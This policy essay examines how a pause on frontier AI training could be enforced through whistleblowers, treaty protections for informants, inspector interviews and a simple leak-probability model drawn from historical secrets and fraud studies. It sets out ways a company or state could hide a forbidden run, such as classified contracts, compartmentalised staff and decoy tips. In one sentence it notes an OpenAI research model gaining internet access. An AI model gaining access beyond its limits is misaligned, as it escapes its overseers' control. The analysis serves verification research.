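Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research nonprofit Forethought, disagreed in a December 2024 analysis. They tentatively concluded that it would be a mistake for Western countries to have only one such project, chiefly because it would concentrate power in too few hands. They were also unsure that it would improve security, since a single project would be a more attractive target for spies.

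A secret government project would also remove most of the outsiders who now examine AI companies. Its evaluators would need clearances, and it would have no investors to mislead. State attorneys general and journalists would struggle to obtain evidence, and staff could no longer resign and describe their work to a competitor. The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, the rival it was most important to keep out. In 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry into one of the project's plants, and Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union during the war.

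### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force and not a national AI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It is also expected to review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents.

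The task force does not seem to have changed any rule on classification or whistleblowing, which a task force cannot do by itself. Its review of incident reporting could lead to a reporting channel for insiders, but nobody seems to have proposed one publicly.

Clayton's two roles could still matter to an insider who reports that a secret program is breaking a pause. As director of national intelligence, he must pass on to Congress the urgent concerns that reach the intelligence community's inspector general. In 2019, an acting director at first failed to pass on the complaint about Ukraine. Clayton now also leads an effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The insider's report would reach Congress through an official with a strong reason to want the program to continue.

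### Moving a forbidden run into a classified contract

A company cannot classify its own training run, so it could use secrecy law to escape a pause only if an agency agreed to order the run. Money would not be a serious obstacle, since the computing for the hidden run in the example would cost about $110 million and each of the 2025 agreements allowed up to $200 million.

Whether the contract would break the pause depends on how the pause is worded. If the company had promised not to train any model above 10^26 operations, a classified run above that limit would break its promise, but the people who knew about it could not lawfully tell the public. If Congress had passed a pause with an exemption for national security, the same run would be legal, and insiders would have no breach to report. If the pause were an agreement between states, the government would be breaking it along with the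 company.

The move would be hard to hide from the company's other staff. The company would need staff with security clearances before it could start, and a commercial team might already know about the planned model. Managers would have to take about 25,000 chips out of ordinary use or find new ones. An embedded evaluator or an uncleared infrastructure engineer could notice that the machines had become off-limits. The evaluator might be allowed to publish this, but not to find out what the machines were doing.

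Public records would help less. Securities rules bar companies from putting classified information in their filings, so investors might never learn of the run. Even unclassified contracts can escape attention. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that almost nobody had noticed a $3.5 million deal with the military's cyberwarfare command, although it was in the federal procurement database.

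Negotiators could close most of this gap by applying the limit to every training run, whoever pays for it, and by making companies declare all their chips, including those assigned to classified work. The Pentagon would probably object that the chip totals would help an enemy estimate its computing capacity. It could give the figures only to cleared inspectors, but other countries would then have to trust inspectors who answered to the government they were checking.

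## Protection for informants in proposed AI treaties

An engineer in a secret government program would be safer if the countries taking part in an AI pause had agreed in advance to protect anyone who reported a breach. No such treaty exists, but several researchers have described what one might contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists ways for countries to check each other's AI work. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

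Two proposals in the catalog depend on insiders. Under the first, states would protect people who report violations, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and would provide reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Under the second, international inspectors would interview people who work on AI, in neutral locations and with guarantees of privacy and safety.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both as "High" and think governments could set them up in less than a year. The rating means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. It also assumes that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks, which they call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The hard part is building a channel that a surveillance state cannot watch, and the catalog does not explain how to do that.

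### Whistleblowers, interviewed employees and spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, describes six "layers" of verification. Three use technology in or around AI chips, and three use people.

| | Whistleblower | Interviewed employee | Recruited spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The insider | The inspectors | Usually a foreign intelligence service |
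| How a breach comes out | The insider reports it on purpose | The employee may let it slip or contradict a colleague | The spy passes on secrets |
| Home state's consent | Given in the treaty | Given in the treaty | None |
| Main weakness | Someone has to dare to speak | A well-prepared group can lie | Other countries cannot easily check the report |

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet germ-weapons scientist, is hard to categorize. He volunteered information as a whistleblower would, but no treaty gave him a way to report it, so he had to go to the embassy of a government with its own interests.

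Interviews could work even if nobody wanted to talk, because everyone involved would have to tell the same false story. More reliable lie detectors would help inspectors, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests funding research on them. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused. Their caution seems right, since a government with a good lie detector could use it on its own staff to find out who had spoken to inspectors.

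### Rotblat's proposal and the Iraqi scientists

The idea of relying on citizens to police a treaty predates proposals for AI treaties. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, called it "societal verification". In a 1993 book on abolishing nuclear weapons, he proposed that every member state pass a law giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Scientists and technicians would be especially useful because they would recognize suspicious work. In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat said that whistleblowing should become part of scientists' ethics, and acknowledged that whistleblowers could face severe consequences, citing Mordechai Vanunu's imprisonment.

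No major arms-control treaty has adopted his proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has wide authority to interview people in states that have accepted its stricter inspection rules, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff, but only with the inspected state's representatives present.

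The UN Security Council went further with Iraq in November 2002. Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview anyone they chose, inside or outside the country, without Iraqi observers, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Hans Blix, who led one of the two inspection teams, was wary of this power and said his team would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. By 7 March 2003 his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed to the inspectors' terms. Blix told the Council that he would soon request interviews abroad, but his team had to leave Iraq 11 days later, before any had taken place.

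American officials treated Iraqi scientists' reluctance to meet inspectors as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so most of those who refused probably had little to reveal. A scientist who fears the government has reason to avoid inspectors whether or not a secret program exists, so a refusal is weak evidence of a breach.

### Regular visits to the inspectors

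Baker and colleagues have a better answer to this fear. The inspectors would control a building near the AI developer's offices, and the state would have to send all relevant employees there at regular intervals. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so guards outside could not tell who had said something. Employees would not need a safe phone or a reason to travel. Ordinary privacy tools such as encrypted messaging would not be enough, because the state might have tampered with an employee's computer or put a camera in the room.

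During the visit, the employee would read the state's declaration about their own work on a screen that neither the employer's representative nor the inspector could see. The inspectors could take a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declaration they had received. This would make a breach easier to recognize. If the declaration said that 25,000 chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a model, an infrastructure engineer would know it was false without knowing anything about the treaty.

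The program would also need rules to protect legitimate secrets. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The parties would agree on the questions inspectors may ask, so employees could tell their own government if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

Visits would have to be frequent to catch a three-month training run. If 5,000 researchers each came for half an hour every three months, the visits would take 10,000 hours a year, enough work for about six full-time interviewers. Including every supplier would be much harder, since some have around 100,000 employees.

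Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to a version of Google's Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI systems take over engineering work, so Baker and colleagues suggest training those systems to report violations too. A cheating state could remove that behavior, but it would need people to do so, and those people could report it.

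### Article X of the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most complete legal protection for informants. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size of the hidden run in the example. A forbidden run could therefore need only about 250 chips for three months. Fewer people would probably know about it, so losing even one potential informant would matter more.

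Article X protects anyone who in good faith provides credible information about a violation, including employees, contractors, officials and suppliers. It also covers their relatives and close associates who are at risk. Members may not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or restrict the movement of these people, and confidentiality agreements cannot limit their reports. Members would offer asylum to informants and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. Mistreating an informant would itself violate the treaty.

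| | Scher and Thiergart's catalog | Six layers | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | People who know of violations | Employees of AI developers and suppliers | Anyone with material information |
| To whom | Not specified | Inspectors from another state or a third party | The treaty's technical body or any member state |
| Channel | Resistant to state surveillance | Regular visits to a secured building | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
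| Protection | Asylum | Anonymity; possibly asylum and rewards | Ban on retaliation; asylum for informants and families |
| Interviews | Neutral locations | Questions agreed in advance | The home state may oversee them |
| Authors' view of feasibility | High, in under a year | Simple, but effectiveness unclear | Technically sufficient, but the political will is missing |

The catalog and the draft share an author, Aaron Scher, so their agreement on asylum is not independent support for it.

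Some of the draft's other provisions would undermine Article X. The treaty's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Another clause protects informants' identities, but the draft does not say which rule prevails. A report from a Chinese or American engineer could therefore reach that engineer's own government. Even without a name, the report might identify its author, because only a few people could have known the details.

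The accused state might also be able to block an inspection. A short-notice inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the Council approved one, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the engineer would have taken a great risk to reach a body that could not act against either of the two leading AI powers without that power's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better because a state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection, although no state has ever requested one.

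### A state that controls travel, phones and families

Suppose an engineer works in a military laboratory in China, where some leading AI staff and their relatives already need permission to travel abroad. A promise of asylum would do little until the engineer left the country, because the 1951 Refugee Convention protects only people who are outside their own country. Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge, though neither could make another government let them leave. A 1949 law allowed in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

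The treaty's ban on restricting movement seems to oblige China to let the engineer leave. But to use it, the engineer would have to identify themselves as an informant or apply for a travel document that few others would want. The government could delay the spouse's passport or question the parents. Article X extends protection to close associates, but hardly anyone could take all their relatives abroad.

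Most informants would therefore have to stay in the country after reporting, so secrecy would matter more to them than asylum. Regular visits by inspectors would hide the conversation, but an inspection soon afterwards could reveal that someone had talked. If only thirty people knew about the site, the government could interrogate all of them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by visiting several sites at once, or by waiting until they had another plausible reason to visit, such as a satellite image. But waiting would allow a three-month training run to finish.

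The state could also hide the people who know about the run from the inspectors, by leaving them off the list of relevant employees or sending impostors. Baker and colleagues would check the list against publications and social media, and test whether the people the state sends know what their jobs require. The draft agreement also allows monitoring of where AI researchers work, so a researcher who left a well-known company for an unnamed post would be an obvious person to interview. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov relied on a similar clue when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in 1942 he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

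Baker and colleagues concede that a state might compartmentalize its program and choose its staff so carefully that everyone involved would lie, which is the hardest case for whistleblowing. Scher still thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Both views can be right because the alternatives are also weak. Inspectors can monitor only the chips they have found, and about half of the research advances behind two well-known models were developed using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips.

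### False reports and planted informants

False reports could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a state has 5,000 AI researchers and one in 500 makes a false report each year, for a total of ten. If forty people know about a real secret program and each has a 5% chance per year of reporting it, inspectors can expect two true reports a year. Five out of six reports would then be false even though the state was cheating. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why inspectors would need easy ways to test a report before asking to enter a site.

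Rewards would bring in more reports, both true and false. Scher cites the SEC's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators could confirm the allegation independently. Under that rule, Curveball, the informant who fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons, would have received nothing. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft, noting that they might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. A treaty body would also need its own fund for rewards, since it would often have no fines to pay them from.

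Governments could abuse the channel. A rival could plant an informant to get inspectors into a military site it wanted to see. A cheating state could send false tips about its own harmless sites, hoping inspectors would stop believing the true ones. The draft limits the damage from planted accusations by allowing at most 20 inspections per country each year, but a cheating state could use up those inspections on decoys to protect its real site.

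Insiders also have to worry that a reporting channel is fake. Scher lists sting operations as a way to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. The insider's own government could also use them to catch informants, as the FBI did when it answered Nathan Laatsch's email to a foreign government. A building staffed by inspectors from several countries would be much harder to fake than an email address.

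### Exempting reports from secrecy laws

Governments have good reasons to keep their power to punish disclosure. Their engineers could reveal unrelated military secrets, and foreign intelligence services would have an excuse to approach them. The draft increases these risks by protecting reports to any member state as well as to the treaty's technical body. An American engineer could take evidence of a breach to Chinese intelligence and claim protection. Governments would be more likely to accept a rule that covered only reports to an international body.

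The main reason to sign would be to get other governments to protect their own insiders, who could then expose cheating there. In exchange, a government that intended to keep its promise would give up the power to punish reports of breaches it did not plan to commit, though false reports would still harm it. A government that planned to cheat might refuse the clause, which would be a useful warning, or sign it and punish informants in secret.

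German law already gives some protection to people who reveal violations of arms treaties. In 1931, a court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets, because his magazine *Die Weltbühne* had revealed in 1929 that Germany was secretly building up an air force in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Since 1968, German criminal law has excluded from its definition of state secrets any violations of agreed arms limits that Germany is hiding from its treaty partners.

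The exemption is much narrower than it sounds. Someone who gives exempt facts to a foreign power, and so creates a danger of serious harm to Germany's external security, can still be punished for treason. Someone who wrongly believes they have found an illegal secret can also be guilty, and is normally expected to have asked a member of parliament for help first. It is unclear whether an AI pause would count as an arms limit, or whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign power.

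A treaty could fix these problems by requiring every member to pass a law with the same wording. The law would allow anyone to tell the treaty body the location, dates and size of a suspected run, even if the information was classified and even if they were honestly mistaken. The draft's ban on criminal action against informants implies that members must amend their secrecy laws, but Article X does not explicitly require this. Without such amendments, American courts might not apply the protection.

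Other members could check that the law existed by reading it. They could also insist that secrecy agreements for AI staff mention the exemption, and that leaders announce it publicly. Scher cites CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. It produced a file of almost 700 pages, but the reports went to the CIA itself, which did not release most of them until 2007. Such orders can get people to talk, but under a treaty the reports would have to go to someone outside the government.

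Checking that a government obeyed the law would be harder, because it could hold a trial in secret or charge an informant with an unrelated crime such as tax evasion. The treaty could require members to report every arrest of a listed AI researcher and let inspectors visit the prisoner. If an engineer stopped coming to the regular visits, the inspectors could ask to see that engineer in person, and the government would have to explain any refusal.

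## How much more likely a leak is from a company than from a state program

A treaty could promise to protect engineers who report a breach, but they would still have to decide to talk. A pause among companies may be easier to police than a pause among states, and the size of that advantage depends largely on how often insiders talk in each setting. Nobody has measured this for AI, but past secrets and studies of corporate fraud allow a rough estimate.

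### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on the four steps from a breach to its exposure. Its last row adds a hidden training run at a California company.

| Case | Knowing | Recognizing | Speaking | Reaching someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records | 3,033 people cleared by 2007 | Few could read the legal basis | Snowden faced up to 30 years in prison | Journalists, then a court ruling nearly two years later |
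| Biopreparat | About 300 of 40,000 officially | Staff heard cover stories and little about the treaty | Pasechnik defected on a trip abroad | Britain, which protested privately after six months |
| Dimona | About 150 of 2,700 | Israel had given only private assurances | Vanunu served 18 years | A newspaper; no inspection followed |
| Iraq's germ weapons | No reliable count | The UN's demands were public | Kamel fled, and died after returning | UN inspectors already at work |
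| OpenAI's three researchers, 2026 | Their own work covered the subject | No rule forbade the designs that worried them | OpenAI dismissed them, for disputed reasons | Outside experts with no power over OpenAI |
| Huawei's Pangu model, 2025 | The model's own team, if the post was genuine | Easy, since the claim was that a team had renamed another company's model | An anonymous post | The public, which could check only part of it |
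| Hidden run in California | Several hundred, unless managers divide the work | Easy if the company wrote the limit down | Dismissal, a lawsuit, perhaps lost equity | The Attorney General, if the run breaks a law |

Neither the OpenAI dispute nor the Huawei post involved a broken pause, so the state cases are better evidence. But companies and states clearly differ in the last two steps, because company staff mostly risk their jobs rather than prison, and a company answers to a government that can search its offices.

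The difference is much smaller in the first two steps. Managers at a company can divide a project so that few people see all of it, as Biopreparat's managers did. A vague promise leaves an employee as unsure whether a breach has occurred as the NSA staff who could not read the president's authorization. The difference can disappear at every step if a company moves its run into a classified contract, or if Beijing approves a Chinese company's breach.

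### A simple model of leaks

Suppose N insiders know about a breach and recognize it, and each has the same small leak rate p, whatever the others do. The chance that one of them stays silent for t years is exp(−p·t), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The secret survives only if all N stay silent, so their chances multiply to give exp(−N·p·t). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

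P = 1 − exp(−N·p·t)

The product N·p·t is the expected number of leaks. When it is small, P is almost equal to it, so doubling the number of informed people nearly doubles the chance of a leak. Once it reaches 3, the chance is already 95%, and adding insiders barely raises it.

### Grimes's estimate and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to test claims such as a faked Moon landing. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each one, he assumed the chance of exposure was at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that.

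| Secret | People counted | Years | Leak rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| The FBI's misleading forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million per person per year, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He concluded that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly have come out within four years. But at the same rate, 5,000 insiders have only a 1% chance of a leak over six months, so a leak is unlikely to expose a short breach.

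In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in Grimes's original paper. When the number of conspirators shrank over time, his graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out going down, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over the whole period, and his results for a constant number of people did not change. In the same online discussion, the writer Martin Robbins objected that three examples could not give a general rate when the rate from one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true but does not make them precise.

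Another problem is that Grimes's formula understates the chance of a leak when many insiders keep a secret for a short time. Grimes first calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which cannot exceed 1, and then treats that chance as the expected number of leaks. The expected number therefore never exceeds one a year, however many people know. With 5,000 insiders and a leak rate of 0.001, his formula gives a 39% chance of a leak in six months, while the simpler formula gives 92%. The simpler formula is right here because five people in a group that size could leak in the same year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper in which Grimes applied his model to the pandemic, has the same limit.

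Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) is the most thorough critique of Grimes. Hagen argues that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look too common, and counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew, which makes each person look too discreet. Grimes had admitted both problems, but nobody knows which is larger.

Hagen is less convincing about Tuskegee. He points out that the deception began in 1932 and so lasted 40 years, and argues from this one case that other large secrets could last as long. Counting 40 years only lowers the estimated leak rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Even at Grimes's own rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so it isn't surprising that one did.

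### A second rate, from Biopreparat

Biopreparat is a closer match for a state that secretly breaks a pause, because the Soviet government was violating a treaty. The organization had existed for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and his defection is the only known leak from that period. If all 40,000 employees count as informed, that is one leak in 600,000 person-years, or 1.7 per million person-years. If only the roughly 300 people with official knowledge count, it is one in 4,500, or about 220 per million.

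The true figure is probably between the two, since some uncleared scientists must have guessed what they were working on. The same calculation for two other state secrets also depends heavily on who counts as informed.

| Program | Years until proof came out | Rate if the whole workforce knew | Rate if only those with access knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 15 | 1.7 in a million (40,000 people) | 220 in a million (300 people) |
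| NSA phone records | 11.7 | 2.9 in a million (30,000 people) | 28 in a million (3,033 people) |
| Dimona | 19 | 19 in a million (2,700 people) | 350 in a million (150 people) |

The last column is more useful for a hidden training run, because N in the model stands for people who understand what they have seen. However, the calculation assumes that the number of people stayed constant, and the NSA total includes people who knew only that a program existed. A single leak is also weak evidence of a program's underlying leak rate, which could easily have been five times the estimate or a small fraction of it.

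The table also leaves out secrets that no insider exposed, such as South Africa's bomb program. Including them would add years to the calculation but no leaks, which would lower the leak rate. For a state program, 250 in a million is therefore a generous guess, and 10 in a million is a cautious one.

### A six-month breach

Suppose a breach lasts six months, long enough to prepare and carry out a large training run. The table gives the chance that at least one insider reveals it in that time. Every value of p is an assumption, and the value for companies has the least support.

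| Informed insiders | Company, p = 0.001 | State, p = 0.00025 | State, p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 22% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 46% | 2% |

The company's leak rate in this table is four times the higher state rate and 100 times the lower one. But the risk of a leak depends just as much on how many people know the secret. If the higher state rate is right, a company that tells 50 people runs a smaller risk than a state that tells 500.

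These numbers are also much less encouraging than the earlier example, which assumed that each of forty OpenAI employees had a 5% chance per year of talking, giving a 40% chance of a leak in three months. With p at 0.001, that chance would be 1%. No past secret discussed here supports a rate as high as 5% for a large group, though somebody who believes that AI researchers are unusually principled might defend it.

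### What corporate fraud suggests about companies

Fraud is the best available check on the company rate, because employees often know about it, the company wants to hide it, and researchers have counted who exposes it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Of the 152 frauds that the company's own management or board did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and the SEC 7%.

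Those are frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients faced new auditors and suspicious journalists, so more of their existing frauds came out than at similar companies. The comparison suggests that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%.

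Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often employees talk. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If only a third of all frauds become known, employees expose about 4% of the total. If 40 people knew about each fraud for a year, the leak rate would be about 0.001, the value in the table. If only ten people knew, it would be about 0.004. The number who knew is a guess, and the two studies define fraud differently, so the calculation shows only that 0.001 is a reasonable order of magnitude. The 0.001 figure may be too low, because an employee who secretly tipped off a journalist would appear in the data as a journalist's discovery.

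Money seems to make employees more willing to speak. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15–30% of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the 2009 study collected $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, the study found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect, though it covered only about two years after they began, too short a time to be sure. Of the named whistleblowers, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

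California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers no reward. If the law makes employees only slightly more willing to talk, a company's leak rate will stay near the value in the table. A reward that tripled the rate to 0.003 would raise the chance that at least one of 500 insiders leaks within six months from 22% to 53%.

Employees also seem to talk more when the person they tell wants to know. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases, nearly all of them people stealing from or cheating their own employer. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and employees sent 55% of the tips, so employees accounted for about 24% of the discoveries. That is twice their share in the 2009 study, where the employer was accused. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction.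 A government that wants to enforce a pause on companies would want to hear about a breach, as a cheated employer would, but in a state program the official who receives the report may have ordered the breach.

Even willing employers took a long time to discover fraud. The typical fraud in the ACFE cases lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, twice as long as the breach in the example.

### Where the model breaks down

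The model assumes that each insider decides independently, but colleagues influence each other. A dismissal can silence a whole department, as Tomek Korbak says happened at OpenAI, and one brave colleague can embolden others, as when DeepMind staff checked their own contracts after Andreas Kirsch published his. Suppose a company is equally likely to have an open culture, where p is 0.002, or a fearful one, where p is practically zero. The average is still 0.001, but with 5,000 insiders the chance of a leak in six months falls from 92% to about 50%, because nobody talks if the culture is fearful. With 50 insiders, the chance stays at about 2%. Shared fear therefore lowers the estimate most where the simple model gives a high chance of a leak.

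Managers also choose who joins a secret project. Suppose 50 of a company's 500 likely project members are potential objectors, each with a 1% chance per year of talking, and the other 450 would never talk. The average leak rate is again 0.001, so the chance of a leak in six months is 22%. If managers replace 40 of the objectors with loyal staff, that chance falls to 5%. States have an advantage because they vet people before granting a clearance. But a company might not need to ask anyone about their views, since some objectors resign, as Sofia Liguori did from Google DeepMind.

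A leak may also come too late. If a regulator needed two months to check a report and stop the run, only leaks in the first four months would help, and the chance of a useful leak from 500 company insiders would fall from 22% to 15%. The delay could be far longer between states. Western inspectors reached Biopreparat's laboratories more than fourteen months after Pasechnik defected. Leaks are also unlikely in the first weeks, before insiders understand what they are seeing. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and a company that wants a trained model needs it only until the run ends.

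Later exposure can still deter cheating, because insiders will remember what happened. If 500 people each had a leak rate of 0.001 a year, the chance that at least one would talk within five years is 92%. At the higher state rate it is 46%. This gives an executive who expects to be running a listed company in five years more reason to worry than a government that expects to have a decisive lead by then.

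One leak is often not enough. Hagen lists several people who revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did, including Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who in 2006 described his company's cooperation with the agency. Congress took an interest, but little changed. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group of Black professionals who wrote to two major newspapers about it got no response. Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors hundreds of letters before he exposed the FBI laboratory.

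The model can allow for this with one more factor, q, the share of leaks that convince someone able to act:

P = 1 − exp(−N·p·q·t)

If one leak in three succeeded, the chance of exposure with 500 company insiders would fall from 22% to 8%. Leaks from companies are probably more likely to succeed, since a regulator with a search warrant can inspect the machines. A government accused by another state can deny the claim and refuse entry, so even a true report may remain unconfirmed. This difference could widen the gap between companies and states more than the fear of prison does, but no study seems to have measured it.

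### When AI agents do more of the work

AI agents are programs that can carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little supervision. Baker and colleagues noted that as agents take over more of the work of building AI models, fewer people need to know about a hidden training run.

In the model, this would make a bigger difference at companies. Suppose agents let a company do with 100 informed people what now takes 500. The chance of a leak in six months would fall from 22% to 5%. With p at 0.00025, a state program that shrank by the same proportion would go from 6% to about 1%. The company would still be about four times as likely to leak, but the gap would narrow from 16 percentage points to less than four.

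If the staff shrank during the breach, the corrected version of Grimes's formula would add up the risk month by month. A team that fell steadily from 500 to 100 people over six months would have the same risk of a leak as a constant team of 300, about 14%.

States might also benefit because a secret program run mostly by AI agents would need far fewer human experts. Those experts have to pass a background check and be willing to disappear from public research, and inspectors could notice their disappearance.

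Automation has limits as a way to keep secrets. People still have to supply the power, repair the chips and pay for both, although they may not understand what they see. Agents also leave detailed records of what they do, so one engineer could leak better evidence than a whole department could once have described from memory. An agent could also leak information by accident if it gained internet access the way an OpenAI research model did in September 2026.

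### How much easier a company pause is to police

One argument that a pause is much easier to police at companies than in state programs is that companies are more likely to leak. Suppose 500 people know about a company's run and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, while a state hides the same run among 150 cleared people who each have a 0.025% chance. The chance of a leak within six months is 22% for the company and 2% for the state. The company is more than ten times as likely to leak, and a regulator is also more likely to act on the report.

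A government can also widen this gap by paying rewards, protecting contractors and writing the pause into law, so that every employee has a clear violation to report. It has little reason to do any of this for people who would expose its own cheating. Outsiders such as auditors can also expose wrongdoing at companies. In the 2009 fraud study, the share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after accounting rules gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Auditors also changed for other reasons in those years, notably the Enron scandal, but a similar duty for evaluators embedded in AI companies could give engineers someone to talk to, and the evaluators could discover a violation even if the engineers stayed silent.

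One argument that the gain is small is that a company that meant to cheat would not tell 500 people. If it told only 50 and halved its leak rate by leaving out likely objectors, the chance of a leak within six months would be about 1%, compared with 0.6% for a state program with 50 insiders. The company would still be nearly twice as likely to leak, but nobody could rely on a leak from either. Frauds at large companies mostly stay hidden, even though prosecutors, investors and reporters are looking for them. A government that wants its companies to win an AI race may also prefer not to hear about a breach, in which case a company engineer would have no one better to report to than a state official would.

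The first case is stronger for pauses that limit computing power, because a run on 25,000 chips today needs more than 50 people. Insiders are then a real threat to a company's secret but a remote threat to a state program's. The second case is stronger for a pause on a particular design or training method, like the one Mikita Balesni proposed, because a dozen people might be able to break it. With 12 insiders, a company leak rate of 0.001 gives a 0.6% chance of exposure in six months. If rewards made each insider ten times as likely to talk, the chance would be 6%.
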